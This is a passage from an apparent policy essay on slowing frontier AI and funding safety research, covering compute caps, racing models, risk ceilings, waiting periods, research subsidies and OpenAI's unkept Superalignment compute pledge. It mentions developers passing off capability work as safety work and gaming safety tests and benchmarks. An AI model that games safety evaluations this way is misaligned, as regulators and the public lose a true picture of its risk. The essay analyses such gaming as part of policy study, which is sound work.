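Gan models moving a growing stock of compute between uses and doesn't include a cap, but the same equations can be used to estimate a cap's effect. If a cap halved the developer's total compute throughout the takeoff period and the three shares stayed the same, the period would last about 22 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66%.

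The cap helps here because learning in the model depends on safety's *share* of compute. A safety team with 5% of the chips learns as much each month after the cap as before, even though it has half as many chips. If the half of its learning that uses compute depended on the number of chips instead, with the same square-root returns, the probability of catastrophe would be about 75%, almost the same as without the cap. If all of its learning depended on the number of chips, the probability would rise to about 83%.

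θ and α represent this same disagreement in the race model. Scarcer compute helps if safety research depends mostly on time, thought and access to existing models, and hurts if it depends mostly on large experiments.

For slower capability research to reduce hazard, safety researchers must also learn enough in the extra time. When Gan lowers the productivity of safety research below about a sixth of its baseline, slowing capability research adds hazard, because people spend more months exposed to dangerous systems without enough safety progress to compensate.

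### Safety spending while the race continues

A single regulated developer has no competitors to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers in the same takeoff period. Each chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research, and arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. If any of them causes a catastrophe, all three lose their stakes.

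Each of the three developers has two reasons to go faster than is good for the group. It ignores the hazard its speed creates for the other two, and it can take the prize from them by arriving first. Gan measures the combined effect of these incentives using cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. A cut of 0.0025 is enough under a common rule that sets one research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff.

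The table shows how several changes affect the probability of catastrophe. Every developer uses 5% of its compute for safety unless otherwise noted.

| Situation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three developers race | 75% |
| One developer nearly stops capability research and the others respond | 57% |
| All use 25% of compute for safety and race | 53.6% |
| A head start matters half as much for the prize | 49% |
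| Common rule that delays the end by at most 12 months | 47% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard its own research creates | 33% |
| Common rule with no deadline | 5.8% |
| Common rule with no deadline and 25% for safety | 4.1% |

With the safety share at 25%, racing developers in the model raise capability research from 50% of compute to 75%, leaving none to serve customers. No real company could afford that, but the modeled developers have no reason to keep serving customers because they earn nothing from them during the race.

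That flaw explains only a small part of the result. If the developers had kept capability research at 50%, the risk under Gan's equations would be about 46%, so the extra speed adds roughly 8 percentage points. Most of the gap between 53.6% and 4.1% comes from the length of the takeoff period. A 25% safety share has diminishing returns, so it makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. The common rule lengthens the period from 18 months to 69, which gives safety research 3.8 times as long.

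The 4.1% is an extreme case because, without the extra safety spending, the common rule leaves 0.06% of compute for capability research, nearly halting it for almost six years. The model includes no foreign developer that could overtake the three during that time. If they can delay by at most 12 months, the common rule lowers the risk only to 47%, close to what the 25% safety share achieves without a limit on speed. So the comparison shows that safety spending is a poor substitute for a very long delay, but not that it is worse than a modest delay.

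Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that developers would put 50% of their compute into capability research. The model therefore can't show that real developers are racing this hard. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The gain from coordination then shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the contest explains less of that gain.

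Racing also reduces the benefit of better safety methods. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept their original speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66%. This resembles the rebound under a risk price, but competition causes it, even without a charge on risk.

A risk price could remove one of the two reasons to race. If each developer had to account for all the hazard its research creates for the industry, capability research would fall to 3.1% of compute and the probability of catastrophe to 33%. A charge equal to the expected harm to the other two companies would have roughly that effect, and one that also covered harm to the public could slow the race further. By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls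 and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord could lower risk by improving safety work, but developers would still gain just as much from speeding up.

### Could a cap exempt safety compute?

An exemption for safety compute would let a government restrict capability research without restricting safety research. In the race model's production functions, halving only performance compute improves the odds of avoiding disaster for every positive θ (second row of the earlier table). In the earlier example of a company at its cap under Calero's plan, the exemption would cut the cost of a chip-hour for safety from $5 in lost revenue to $2 in rent.

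The same gap makes false labels profitable. A company that passes off a capability experiment as safety research pays $2 for a chip-hour worth $5. If auditors checked one hour in twenty and always recognised a false label, the penalty would have to exceed $60 per mislabelled hour caught to outweigh the $3 gain. A tax of $3 per chip-hour with the same exemption would create the same incentive to mislabel.

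However, auditors may not recognise a false label. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but Gan notes that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research. Companies themselves may not know how much of their compute goes to safety. Using best-effort labels, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, and it plans its compute as a single pool instead of by workload.

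Some work really does serve both purposes, but that overlap doesn't make an exemption useless. Suppose a developer at its cap uses 80 units of compute for performance and 20 for safety, and an exemption lets it add 20 more units for safety. With α and β at 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster change as follows:

| Use of the 20 exempt units | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only safety work | up 41% | up 41% |
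| Work that fully serves both purposes | up 34% | up 13% |
| Only disguised capability work | down 5% | down 20% |

The exemption raises the odds if at least about 11% of the exempt units go to real safety work when θ is 0.5, or about 35% when θ is 2. These thresholds depend on the exemption's limit of 20 units. Without that limit, a developer could relabel all of its capability research as safety work, and the cap would not restrict it.

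Gan compares 13 possible safety technologies, including some in which safety compute also advances capability. The regulator has to fix the shares of compute before knowing which technology is real. When safety work doesn't advance capability, the chosen rule comes within 0.28 percentage points of the best rule available to a fully informed regulator. When it does, the shortfall can reach 5.9 points at the baseline budget, even if customers can use all the compute that research later releases. Because safety work then speeds up progress, customers lose less than expected, and an informed regulator would have used the savings for more safety work. Gan assumes that the regulator correctly observes how developers use their compute, so the 5.9-point figure excludes any loss from mislabeled compute.

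A regulator could discourage companies from disguising capability research as safety research by exempting only experiments whose results are published promptly. In Gan's racing model, developers that immediately publish all their capability findings slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. Publishing only the exempt work would have a much smaller effect, but a company would gain no lead from disguised capability research. AI Futures Project also prefers transparent safety research. However, foreign rivals would get the same findings, and some safety results, such as ways to defeat a model's safeguards, are dangerous to publish.

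A risk price wouldn't depend on how developers label their work, because evaluators would judge the finished system. It also wouldn't change the price of a chip-hour, so safety experiments would cost no more than before. But it would give a company little reason to run experiments that mainly help other developers or that will only matter for systems several years away.

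## How should the rules change as algorithms and safety methods improve?

Rules for AI go out of date as research advances. A compute cap permits more capability each year, and a risk ceiling that was once hard to meet may become easy. A regulator can revise the rule after each invention, or announce a schedule in advance and keep to it. The choice affects research because a revision can take away much of what an invention would have earned.

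### Tightening a compute cap

A cap holds effective compute constant only if it shrinks as fast as algorithmic efficiency grows. If efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP has to fall by almost 9% a month, to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years. A regulator who assumed a threefold gain when the true figure was sixfold would let effective compute double every year. The cap may not need to fall so fast, because some algorithms save less compute in smaller models.

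If the regulator tightens the cap in response to inventions, inventors will expect to lose part of their gain. The developer in the earlier example earns $60 million times the square root of its effective compute and is allowed to use 100 million chip-hours at $2 each. The table shows what it gains each year from doubling its efficiency.

| How the cap responds | New cap (million chip-hours) | Developer's yearly gain |
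|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | $249 million |
| Follows the average efficiency of 100 equal developers | 99 | $246 million |
| Follows the average efficiency of four equal developers | 80 | $199 million |
| Follows this developer's own efficiency | 50 | $100 million |

In the last row, the developer has the same effective compute as at the start. Its remaining gain is the rent it saves on 50 million chip-hours it no longer needs.

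A small firm's invention hardly changes the industry average, so the firm keeps nearly all of its gain. If the inventor is one of four large developers, it loses a fifth of its gain. Each of its three rivals also loses about $23 million a year, because their cap falls and they have no better algorithm to make up for it.

These figures are for an inventor that keeps its algorithm secret. If it published the algorithm and everyone adopted it, average efficiency would double and the cap would halve. Tightening the cap as average efficiency rises therefore gives large developers a reason to hide efficient algorithms from the regulator as well as from each other.

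The loss is smaller if the regulator responds slowly. With a two-year delay, even the developer in the last row would gain $249 million a year until the regulator responded. Competition for rank also preserves the reward for improving efficiency. If two equally efficient developers divide a $1 billion market in proportion to effective compute, one that doubles its efficiency raises its share from half to two thirds, which is worth $167 million a year. It keeps this gain however far the regulator lowers the cap for both.

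A compute tax revised to hold effective compute constant would take the developer's whole gain from greater efficiency. In the same example, a tax of $1 per chip-hour leads the developer to rent 100 million chip-hours, at a total cost of $300 million. If the developer doubled its efficiency, the regulator would have to raise the tax to $4. The developer would then rent 50 million chip-hours at $6 each, including tax, and would again spend $300 million. If the tax had stayed at $1, the developer would have gained $300 million a year.

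Tightening a compute rule as algorithms improve weakens the reward for making them more efficient. This may be an advantage if the rule exists to slow dangerous capabilities, because the regulator then wants less research on reaching them with fewer chips. But tightening a risk ceiling as safety methods improve would discourage safety research. A developer that halved the danger of each unit of capability could normally double its capability, but if the regulator then halved the ceiling, the developer would gain nothing from the method. A ceiling that falls on a schedule published years ahead avoids this problem, because no developer's invention changes the schedule. The risk is that the regulator forecasts badly and has to keep a ceiling that is too strict or too loose.

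### A tax fixed in advance or revised later

Economists have studied the same problem in pollution policy, asking whether a government can commit to a rule before firms invent. In the earlier pollution example, a device halves the cost of removing each unit, and a tax of 50 makes the device worth 125 to the last firm that adopts it. Suppose the marginal harm is 10 times the number of units each firm still emits. Before the invention, each firm emits 5 units, so the marginal harm is 50 and the tax is right. Once every firm has the device, the best outcome is for each to emit 3.33 units, where the marginal harm and the marginal cost of removal are both about 33.

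| Rule | Price after everyone adopts | Gain to the last adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Tax fixed at 50 | 50 | 125 |
| Tax revised after the invention | 33 | 56 |
| Permits revised to 3.33 per firm | 33 | 56 |
| Permits fixed at 5 per firm | 25 | 31 |

Revising the rules lowers the reward for innovation under a tax and raises it under permits, until the two are equal. *Carbon markets and technological innovation* (Weber and Neuhoff, 2010) reports that the economist Denicolò found the same for a single leading inventor. When the government could revise the policy after the invention, taxes and permits gave identical incentives and were equally good for society. When it committed to a policy in advance, the tax gave a stronger incentive than permits and left society better off.

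But a government that promised a tax of 50 has a reason to break its promise after the invention, because the last unit of pollution then does less than 50 in harm. Inventors who expect the government to break its promise will do less research from the start. A risk price is less exposed to this problem because it charges for expected harm in dollars. When a safety invention reduces expected harm, the bill can fall while the rate stays at $1 per dollar of expected harm. The problem returns if the government keeps changing the rate to hit a target probability of catastrophe.

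Weber and Neuhoff's own model adds uncertainty about the economy. The regulator commits to a cap on emissions and to a minimum and maximum permit price. Firms decide how much research to do before they know how much they will want to emit. If the permit price falls to the minimum, the regulator buys permits back, and if it reaches the maximum, the regulator sells more. A tax is the special case where the two prices are equal.

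They find that the more effectively research lowers the cost of abatement, the stronger the case for a quantity limit over a tax. One reason is that permit prices vary, while a tax is fixed. In their model, the reward for research rises with the square of the price. A steady price of 50 gives a square of 2,500, while a price equally likely to be 25 or 75 gives an average square of 3,125, so the average reward is 25% higher.

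More effective research also lowers the best cap. The expected permit price can therefore rise even as abatement gets cheaper, though it falls once the new technology is widely used. For risk permits, this suggests that a government expecting productive safety research should set a stricter ceiling from the start. The same reasoning does not apply to compute caps, because a better algorithm gives developers more capability within the cap without reducing the harm.

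A minimum permit price could keep safety research profitable after a good method spreads. The American sulphur market failed to do this for research on clean technology. A maximum price is harder to defend when the risk is catastrophic, because the government would have to sell permits beyond its own cap.

### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator knows how much an invention achieves. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how productive safety research is. A rule that sets fixed shares of compute for serving customers, capability research and safety research also fixes the dates at which new capabilities arrive, but the level of risk then depends on how well the safety research goes. A ceiling on monthly risk limits the risk but leaves the dates uncertain, because the developer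 has to wait longer for new capabilities if safety research goes badly.

The scenario uses the takeoff period from Gan's papers on safety compute and racing. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. The regulator promises to keep monthly hazard below about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. The takeoff period can therefore last at most 30 months.

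Without any safety research, the hazard from operating the final system would be 2.82 a month, a rate at which one would expect a catastrophe within about 11 days. The ceiling for the three companies together is 0.0492 a month. Safety research therefore has to cut the hazard about 57-fold, which takes 5.8 halvings:

- At its usual 5% share of compute, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.
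- With all compute on safety, learning is only about 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. One halving then takes 2.9 months.
- All 5.8 halvings take about 17 months, which fits within the 30-month limit.

That figure is a minimum because it assumes a developer uses all its compute for safety, which would leave none for building anything. It also depends on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be. If the research is less than 57% as productive as that, the halvings take more than 30 months and no plan can fulfill both promises.

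Gan's solution is for the developer to spend a year using all its compute for safety research before it develops further. Compute quadruples over that year, so the developer can then follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Every capability arrives exactly a year late. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The probability of catastrophe is 2% at the assumed productivity and 8% at 69% of it, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

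Customers would get no service for 30 months, losing all of the value of AI services over two years and 13% of it over five years. Few companies could survive that, so the 8% is better read as a measure of what safety research could achieve than as a forecast for any real business. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as assumed, a plan with smaller losses would be enough. The developer would learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39% of its compute. Customers would lose about half of the two-year value and 4.1% of the five-year value, and the probability of catastrophe would be 8% at the assumed productivity.

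The ceiling itself offers much weaker protection than these figures suggest. If hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77%. The risk in Gan's plan is low because hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period. A regulator concerned with total risk would do better to limit the sum of the monthly hazards.

Fixed shares fail in a different way, by ending the takeoff period on schedule whether or not the safety research works. Gan tests a rule that gives 7.7% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety, under which the period ends at month 30. If the safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with each dangerous system for longer. Under a ceiling, the delay grows from 12 months to 25 if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and to 52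 if it is a quarter as productive, by which time a rival would probably have overtaken the developer.

The developer in Gan's model follows the rule, but a real developer would respond to incentives. Under fixed shares, a better safety method doesn't let the developer release anything sooner, so it has little reason to care how much its safety budget achieves. Under a binding ceiling, each improvement in safety shortens the wait before release.

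### How productive is safety research?

Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard. The 8.3% a month is fitted to the same AI Futures Project judgments that the paper on safety compute uses, and the rival's one-year lag also comes from that project. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, much lower than 75%.

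In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment, meaning work to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. This too is a judgment, and Amodei heads a company that would do much of the research.

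Two quantities would have to be measured: how much a month of research lowers the danger of current systems, and how much of what researchers learn still works on stronger ones. In Gan's scenario, if half of that knowledge became useless by the end of the takeoff period, a year of learning first would no longer be enough to keep both promises at the assumed productivity.

The same two quantities determine when a pause does the most good. Under the assumptions above, a 12-month pause that moves capability compute into safety works best at the very start, where it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The first day would still be the best start even if improving AI systems did more of the safety research themselves and tripled its productivity over the takeoff period. Waiting is clearly better only if productivity triples and half of the early knowledge also fades, in which case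 the best start is month 9 and the pause cuts the probability to 27%.

### Speed limits and restraint between rivals

A regulator that learns as it goes faces the commitment problem again, because developers may try to influence its next decision. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that the regulator would never want to abandon. In their model, people learn about a technology's dangers both by using more of it and by waiting. Using more is risky because nobody can undo it, and waiting delays the benefits. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, since it gains more from success or suffers less from harm.

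One proposed answer is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator sets a maximum scale for the technology, based on everything learned so far, and charges the developer nothing below that limit. This rule gives society the best worst-case result, whatever the developer privately learns. It is also the only rule with this property that the regulator has no reason to replace later, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

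The limit works without a tax below it because a company that wants to expand more than society wants it to, but still goes slower than the law allows, has probably seen a reason to wait. The regulator then gains nothing by pushing it to go faster or slower.

The result still holds when the technology can become safer over time, which makes waiting more valuable. But in that version of the model, the improvement in safety depends on the date and the scale of the technology, and the developer can't speed it up by spending money. The model therefore solves the commitment problem but doesn't show how to reward safety research. A developer that can make its systems safer would still need another reason to do so, such as a risk price or a limit that rises when its safety work succeeds.

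Competing developers might also slow down without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to raise capability while safety advances at its own steady rate. If the leading system's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race, or they can pace by keeping capability level with safety once it reaches that point.

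Take one of their numerical settings, in which a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's. Assume that the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on how fast safety advances, compared with a firm at full speed:

| Speed of safety progress | Firms can't sustain pacing if hazard is below | Racing at all times stops being an equilibrium if hazard is above |
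|---|---|---|
| Half of full speed | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Nine tenths of full speed | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Between the two figures, firms may either race or pace themselves, and they may race simply because each expects the other to. At a hazard of 0.3, they race if safety advances at half speed but can sustain pacing if it advances at nine-tenths speed, because they then give up little growth by staying level with safety.

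Safety research can also encourage firms to race. If a new method made running ahead of safety less dangerous, lowering the hazard from 0.3 to 0.05, firms would race even in the second row. Research favours restraint when it raises the level of capability people can safely control, but weakens restraint when it only makes running ahead of safety less deadly.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide a new system before deploying it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate hazards, restraint then lasts only if systems can't stay hidden for long. Neither firm in the model can invest in safety, so the paper addresses when developers would accept a slower pace but barely covers who would do the safety research.

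### Proposals to pace the frontier

The AI Futures Project has set out four ways to slow a leading developer, which Gan describes using the project's example figures. Amodei has proposed others. The right-hand column is an inference from the incentives discussed so far.

| Proposal | Research it would reward |
|---|---|
| *AI Futures Project:* a temporary pause in capability work, with all compute serving customers | Cheaper inference, and theoretical work that needs no compute |
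| *AI Futures Project:* at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | A large amount of safety research, though not necessarily useful research, and capability methods that need few experiments |
| *AI Futures Project:* a nine-month lag on the models that developers use for AI research | Ways to get more research out of older models |
| *AI Futures Project:* a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, judged by outside assessors | Safety methods that let a developer proceed sooner, and ways to look safer in tests |
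| *Amodei:* a waiting period before a new model may help improve the next one | Safety research on the new model, if the rule permits it |
| *Amodei:* safety standards that rise with capability | Safety methods needed for the next level |

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Embedded evaluators would make it harder to pass off capability work as safety work, though they wouldn't fund any research directly. If they disclosed what developers had built internally, they would also shorten the period of secrecy that undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

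On 30 November he published a second essay with five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists them:

- Developers would have to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or approved third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
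- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- A developer would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that lacked the safeguards its capabilities required.

The waiting period is the closest of these to a speed limit. Anthropic is testing a version on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on the next generation's capabilities, but it may use it for safety and security research once it has checked that internal use is safe. During that time, safety researchers have a better research assistant than capability researchers do. A legal waiting period with the same exception would extend that advantage to two or three months.

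A 90-day wait could also change how developers plan. Because the wait is the same length however large the advance, a developer might release fewer generations with a bigger jump between them. That would work against the rule's purpose if much of the danger comes from the jump. Alternatively, a developer might take many steps, each just too small to count as a large improvement.

Anthropic has also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and is transferring more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, in addition to dozens already moved. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects have continued. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a six-week delay lets the next training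 run start with algorithms about 14% more efficient, which partly offsets the delay. Transferring staff affects research more directly because it moves people from other work to safety and related work.

Common Dreams (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the principles but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted contained none of them.

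Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models case by case because nobody can reliably tell what a model might later do. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their objection applies to every proposal in the table that relies on a judgment of risk, including their own organisation's 1% limit. Waiting periods and compute shares avoid that judgment, but they don't distinguish productive safety programmes from useless ones.

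## Should a tax or cap be paired with direct support for safety research?

Waiting periods and speed limits give safety researchers more time, but they don't pay for the research. A government could pay for some of it directly, through grants, tax credits or free computing time. The case for combining this support with a tax or cap is that two problems hold safety research back, and one charge generally can't correct both.

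### Two problems and one charge

Developers don't bear all the harm they risk causing, and a risk price can correct that. They also don't collect all the benefit of their safety discoveries, because competitors can copy a published method for free. Arbel (2026), who proposes rewarding AI safety in *Catalytic Regulation*, points out that a company whose safety methods help it win customers has a reason to keep those methods secret, even if sharing them would benefit the public. In 1959, Volvo instead let its competitors use the three-point seat belt.

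Suppose five developers each run a system with expected harm of $100 million a year, and each pays a risk price of $1 per dollar of expected harm. A new safety method would halve the harm from all five systems. It would cost $120 million to invent and, for simplicity, would be useful for only one year. If competitors can copy it, the inventor saves only $50 million, so nobody invents it, even though it would prevent $250 million in harm.

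A charge of $2.40 per dollar of harm would make the invention worthwhile. But a developer whose system is worth $200 million to its users and does $100 million of harm would then owe $240 million and withdraw the system, even though it does more good than harm. A $70 million grant would pay for the same invention and leave the charge at $1 per dollar of harm.

If a grant funds a safety method that costs $10 million a year to run, a developer that pays nothing for the harm it risks has little reason to use it. A compute tax or cap doesn't fix this, because neither rewards safety work. The government would have to pay developers to use safety methods as well as to invent them, or require their use by law.

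### Why a carbon tax needs a research subsidy

Economists call the study of which technologies researchers choose to improve "directed technical change". *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that makes its final product from clean and dirty inputs. Only the dirty inputs damage the environment. In each period, scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty machines, and a successful scientist earns the profits from the improved machine for one period.

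Three forces determine which research pays better:

- **Price:** the scarcer input sells for more, which favours research in the less developed sector.
- **Market size:** an improvement earns more in a sector where more people use the machines.
- **Past knowledge:** each invention builds on earlier ones, so the same percentage improvement is worth more in the more advanced sector.

If scientists are equally likely to succeed in either sector, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is roughly:

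(A_clean / A_dirty)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Clean research earns about 40% as much as dirty research if clean technology is half as advanced, machines have a one-third share in production, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily clean inputs can replace dirty ones, is 3. All scientists then work on dirty machines, the technology gap widens, and the environment eventually collapses.

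A subsidy that adds a little over 150% to the profits from clean research would make every scientist switch. If research improves machines by 2% a year, the government has to pay the subsidy for 36 years. By then clean technology is ahead, and scientists keep working on it without support.

The economy grows slowly while scientists improve a technology that few people use yet. Waiting to switch prolongs this slow growth because dirty technology gets further ahead. With the same numbers, if dirty technology starts out twice as advanced as clean technology, the economy needs three years to grow as much as it would otherwise have grown in one. It needs six years if dirty technology is four times as advanced, and 14 if it is eight times as advanced.

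How long the government has to intervene depends on ε:

| Can clean inputs replace dirty ones? | ε (when α is one third) | What prevents disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | 1.5 or more | A temporary research subsidy, if the environment starts in good enough condition |
| Partly | Between 1 and 1.5 | Permanent intervention |
| No, production needs both | Below 1 | An end to long-run growth |

The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean research. (It also subsidises the use of machines, because patent holders charge too much for them.) The tax reduces pollution now, and the subsidy steers research toward cleaner technology for the future. A government that used only a carbon tax would typically have to set it higher to redirect research, which would cut current production too much. Longer patents wouldn't remove the need for the subsidy, because later inventors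 would still learn from clean inventions without paying the full value of what they learned.

### Is safe AI a rival product?

Some safer AI products can replace more dangerous ones, just as solar power can replace coal power. For example, a bank could use a narrow fraud-detection model instead of a general agent with access to its systems. If customers switched easily, a temporary subsidy for safer products might be enough. Aghion and colleagues studied car patents and found that firms built on other companies' inventions as well as their own, so early support for one firm can also help others.

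Most safety research tries to make capable systems less dangerous, and its results have no use without such a system. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a similar case, with only one kind of machine, which scientists can make either more productive or less polluting. A research subsidy can still prevent disaster, but it has to be permanent, because cleaner machines never replace dirty ones. It also slows long-run growth by moving scientists away from productivity research. A carbon tax and a research subsidy together are still the best policy if patents expire or inventions help later researchers. For AI, this suggests a permanent budget for safety research.

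Without a policy, nobody in the model works on inventions that lower the pollution rate of the whole economy or help the environment recover, because nobody can sell the benefit. The closest AI equivalents are tests and defences that protect the public no matter which company built the dangerous system, so private research on these may be the scarcest.

Customers already pay for other safety methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists it as a current method for making AI follow human intentions. It also makes chatbots more useful, so a subsidy for such methods might speed up capability gains. Tsoy finds that competition can even lead firms that build products on another company's model, but not the company that supplies it, to spend more on everyday safety than is best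 for the industry's profits. The case for public money is therefore strongest where a method would reduce danger without improving the product.

### Five forms of support

| Form | What it rewards | How recipients could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Promising proposals | Describing capability work as safety work |
| Tax credits | Spending that a company classifies as safety research | Claiming for work it would have done anyway |
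| Prizes | A result that the sponsor specified in advance | Meeting the test without solving the problem |
| Public compute | Experiments that outside researchers couldn't otherwise afford | Running capability experiments |
| Required safety shares | Using compute or money for safety, whatever it achieves | Relabelling other work, or running useless experiments |

Grants suit early research whose results nobody can specify in advance, and the funder can require publication. Existing programmes are small. In February 2026, the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that the Alignment Project had more than £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund is less than 0.2% of the $25 billion that Astral Codex Ten assumes one large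 training run would cost.

Large private donations don't necessarily fund much safety research. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that OpenAI's controlling nonprofit promised $1 billion over a year, after an earlier $25 billion pledge with no time frame. The stated purposes include health research and reducing AI's effects on jobs and children's mental health. These may be good causes, but they are different from preventing a loss of control over advanced AI systems.

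Tax credits reach researchers inside AI companies, who have access to the most capable models. Arbel would base the credits on the 1983 US tax credit for research on rare diseases. In the following decades, regulators approved hundreds of drugs for diseases that companies had neglected. Arbel also proposes a credit for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate, for example 10% of the price per token. This credit would also reward foreign developers that sell certified services in the United States, but only for the properties the certificate covers.

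A prize pays nothing for failure, so the sponsor doesn't have to judge proposals. But researchers have to pay for the work first, which favours rich companies, and the sponsor has to know what success would look like. Arbel also suggests a public safety leaderboard and a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices. He thinks companies can't reliably fake the achievements behind such honours. That seems too optimistic for a leaderboard. He also reports that safety benchmarks closely track general capability, so a company could move up simply by building a stronger model.

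Patents could let inventors profit when competitors copy their safety methods, at no cost to taxpayers. Arbel suggests that developers license these methods to everyone on fair terms for a modest royalty. In the five-developer example, a royalty of $20 million from each of the four competitors would raise the inventor's gain from $50 million to $130 million, enough to cover the $120 million cost. But the inventor would need to know who was using the method, and developers keep much of their training secret.

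Public compute matters more under a cap than under a tax. If the law limits a developer's chip-hours, a cash grant can't buy more of them, and safety experiments still displace other work. The government would have to provide compute outside the cap or exempt safety work, and an exemption would encourage developers to label other work as safety research. Under a compute tax, developers can still buy more compute, so a grant or tax refund is enough.

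### Required shares and OpenAI's broken pledge

A required share makes developers pay for safety research themselves. Gan reports that Bengio and colleagues (2024) called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The amount depends on what the fraction applies to. In Gan's starting allocation, capability and safety research together use 55% of a developer's compute, and safety alone uses 5%. A third of the 55% would be about 18% of the developer's total compute.

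OpenAI made the best-known voluntary pledge in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Because the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, it would not grow with the company. If a developer's compute triples every year, a fifth of the original amount is less than 1% of what it has three years later.

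In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20%. One said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the final year. Managers also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Arbel puts the team's share at 1% to 2%.

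OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, said when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, chief executive Sam Altman later reaffirmed a commitment of at least 20% of computing resources to "safety measures", a much broader category than superintelligence research. The original announcement had also said that many teams would contribute, so the team's share is not an exact measure of how much of the promise OpenAI kept.

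A legal requirement could avoid these ambiguities by stating which compute counts, over what period it is measured, and who checks it. Requiring publication would let other researchers judge the quality of the experiments.

### How much to spend, and whether chips should pay

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American regulators place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In his model, people give up some consumption now to improve their chance of surviving AI. If s is the share of income they spend on this, the best choice satisfies:

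s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending to reduce it rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With cautious values of 1% for δ, 0.01 for η and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

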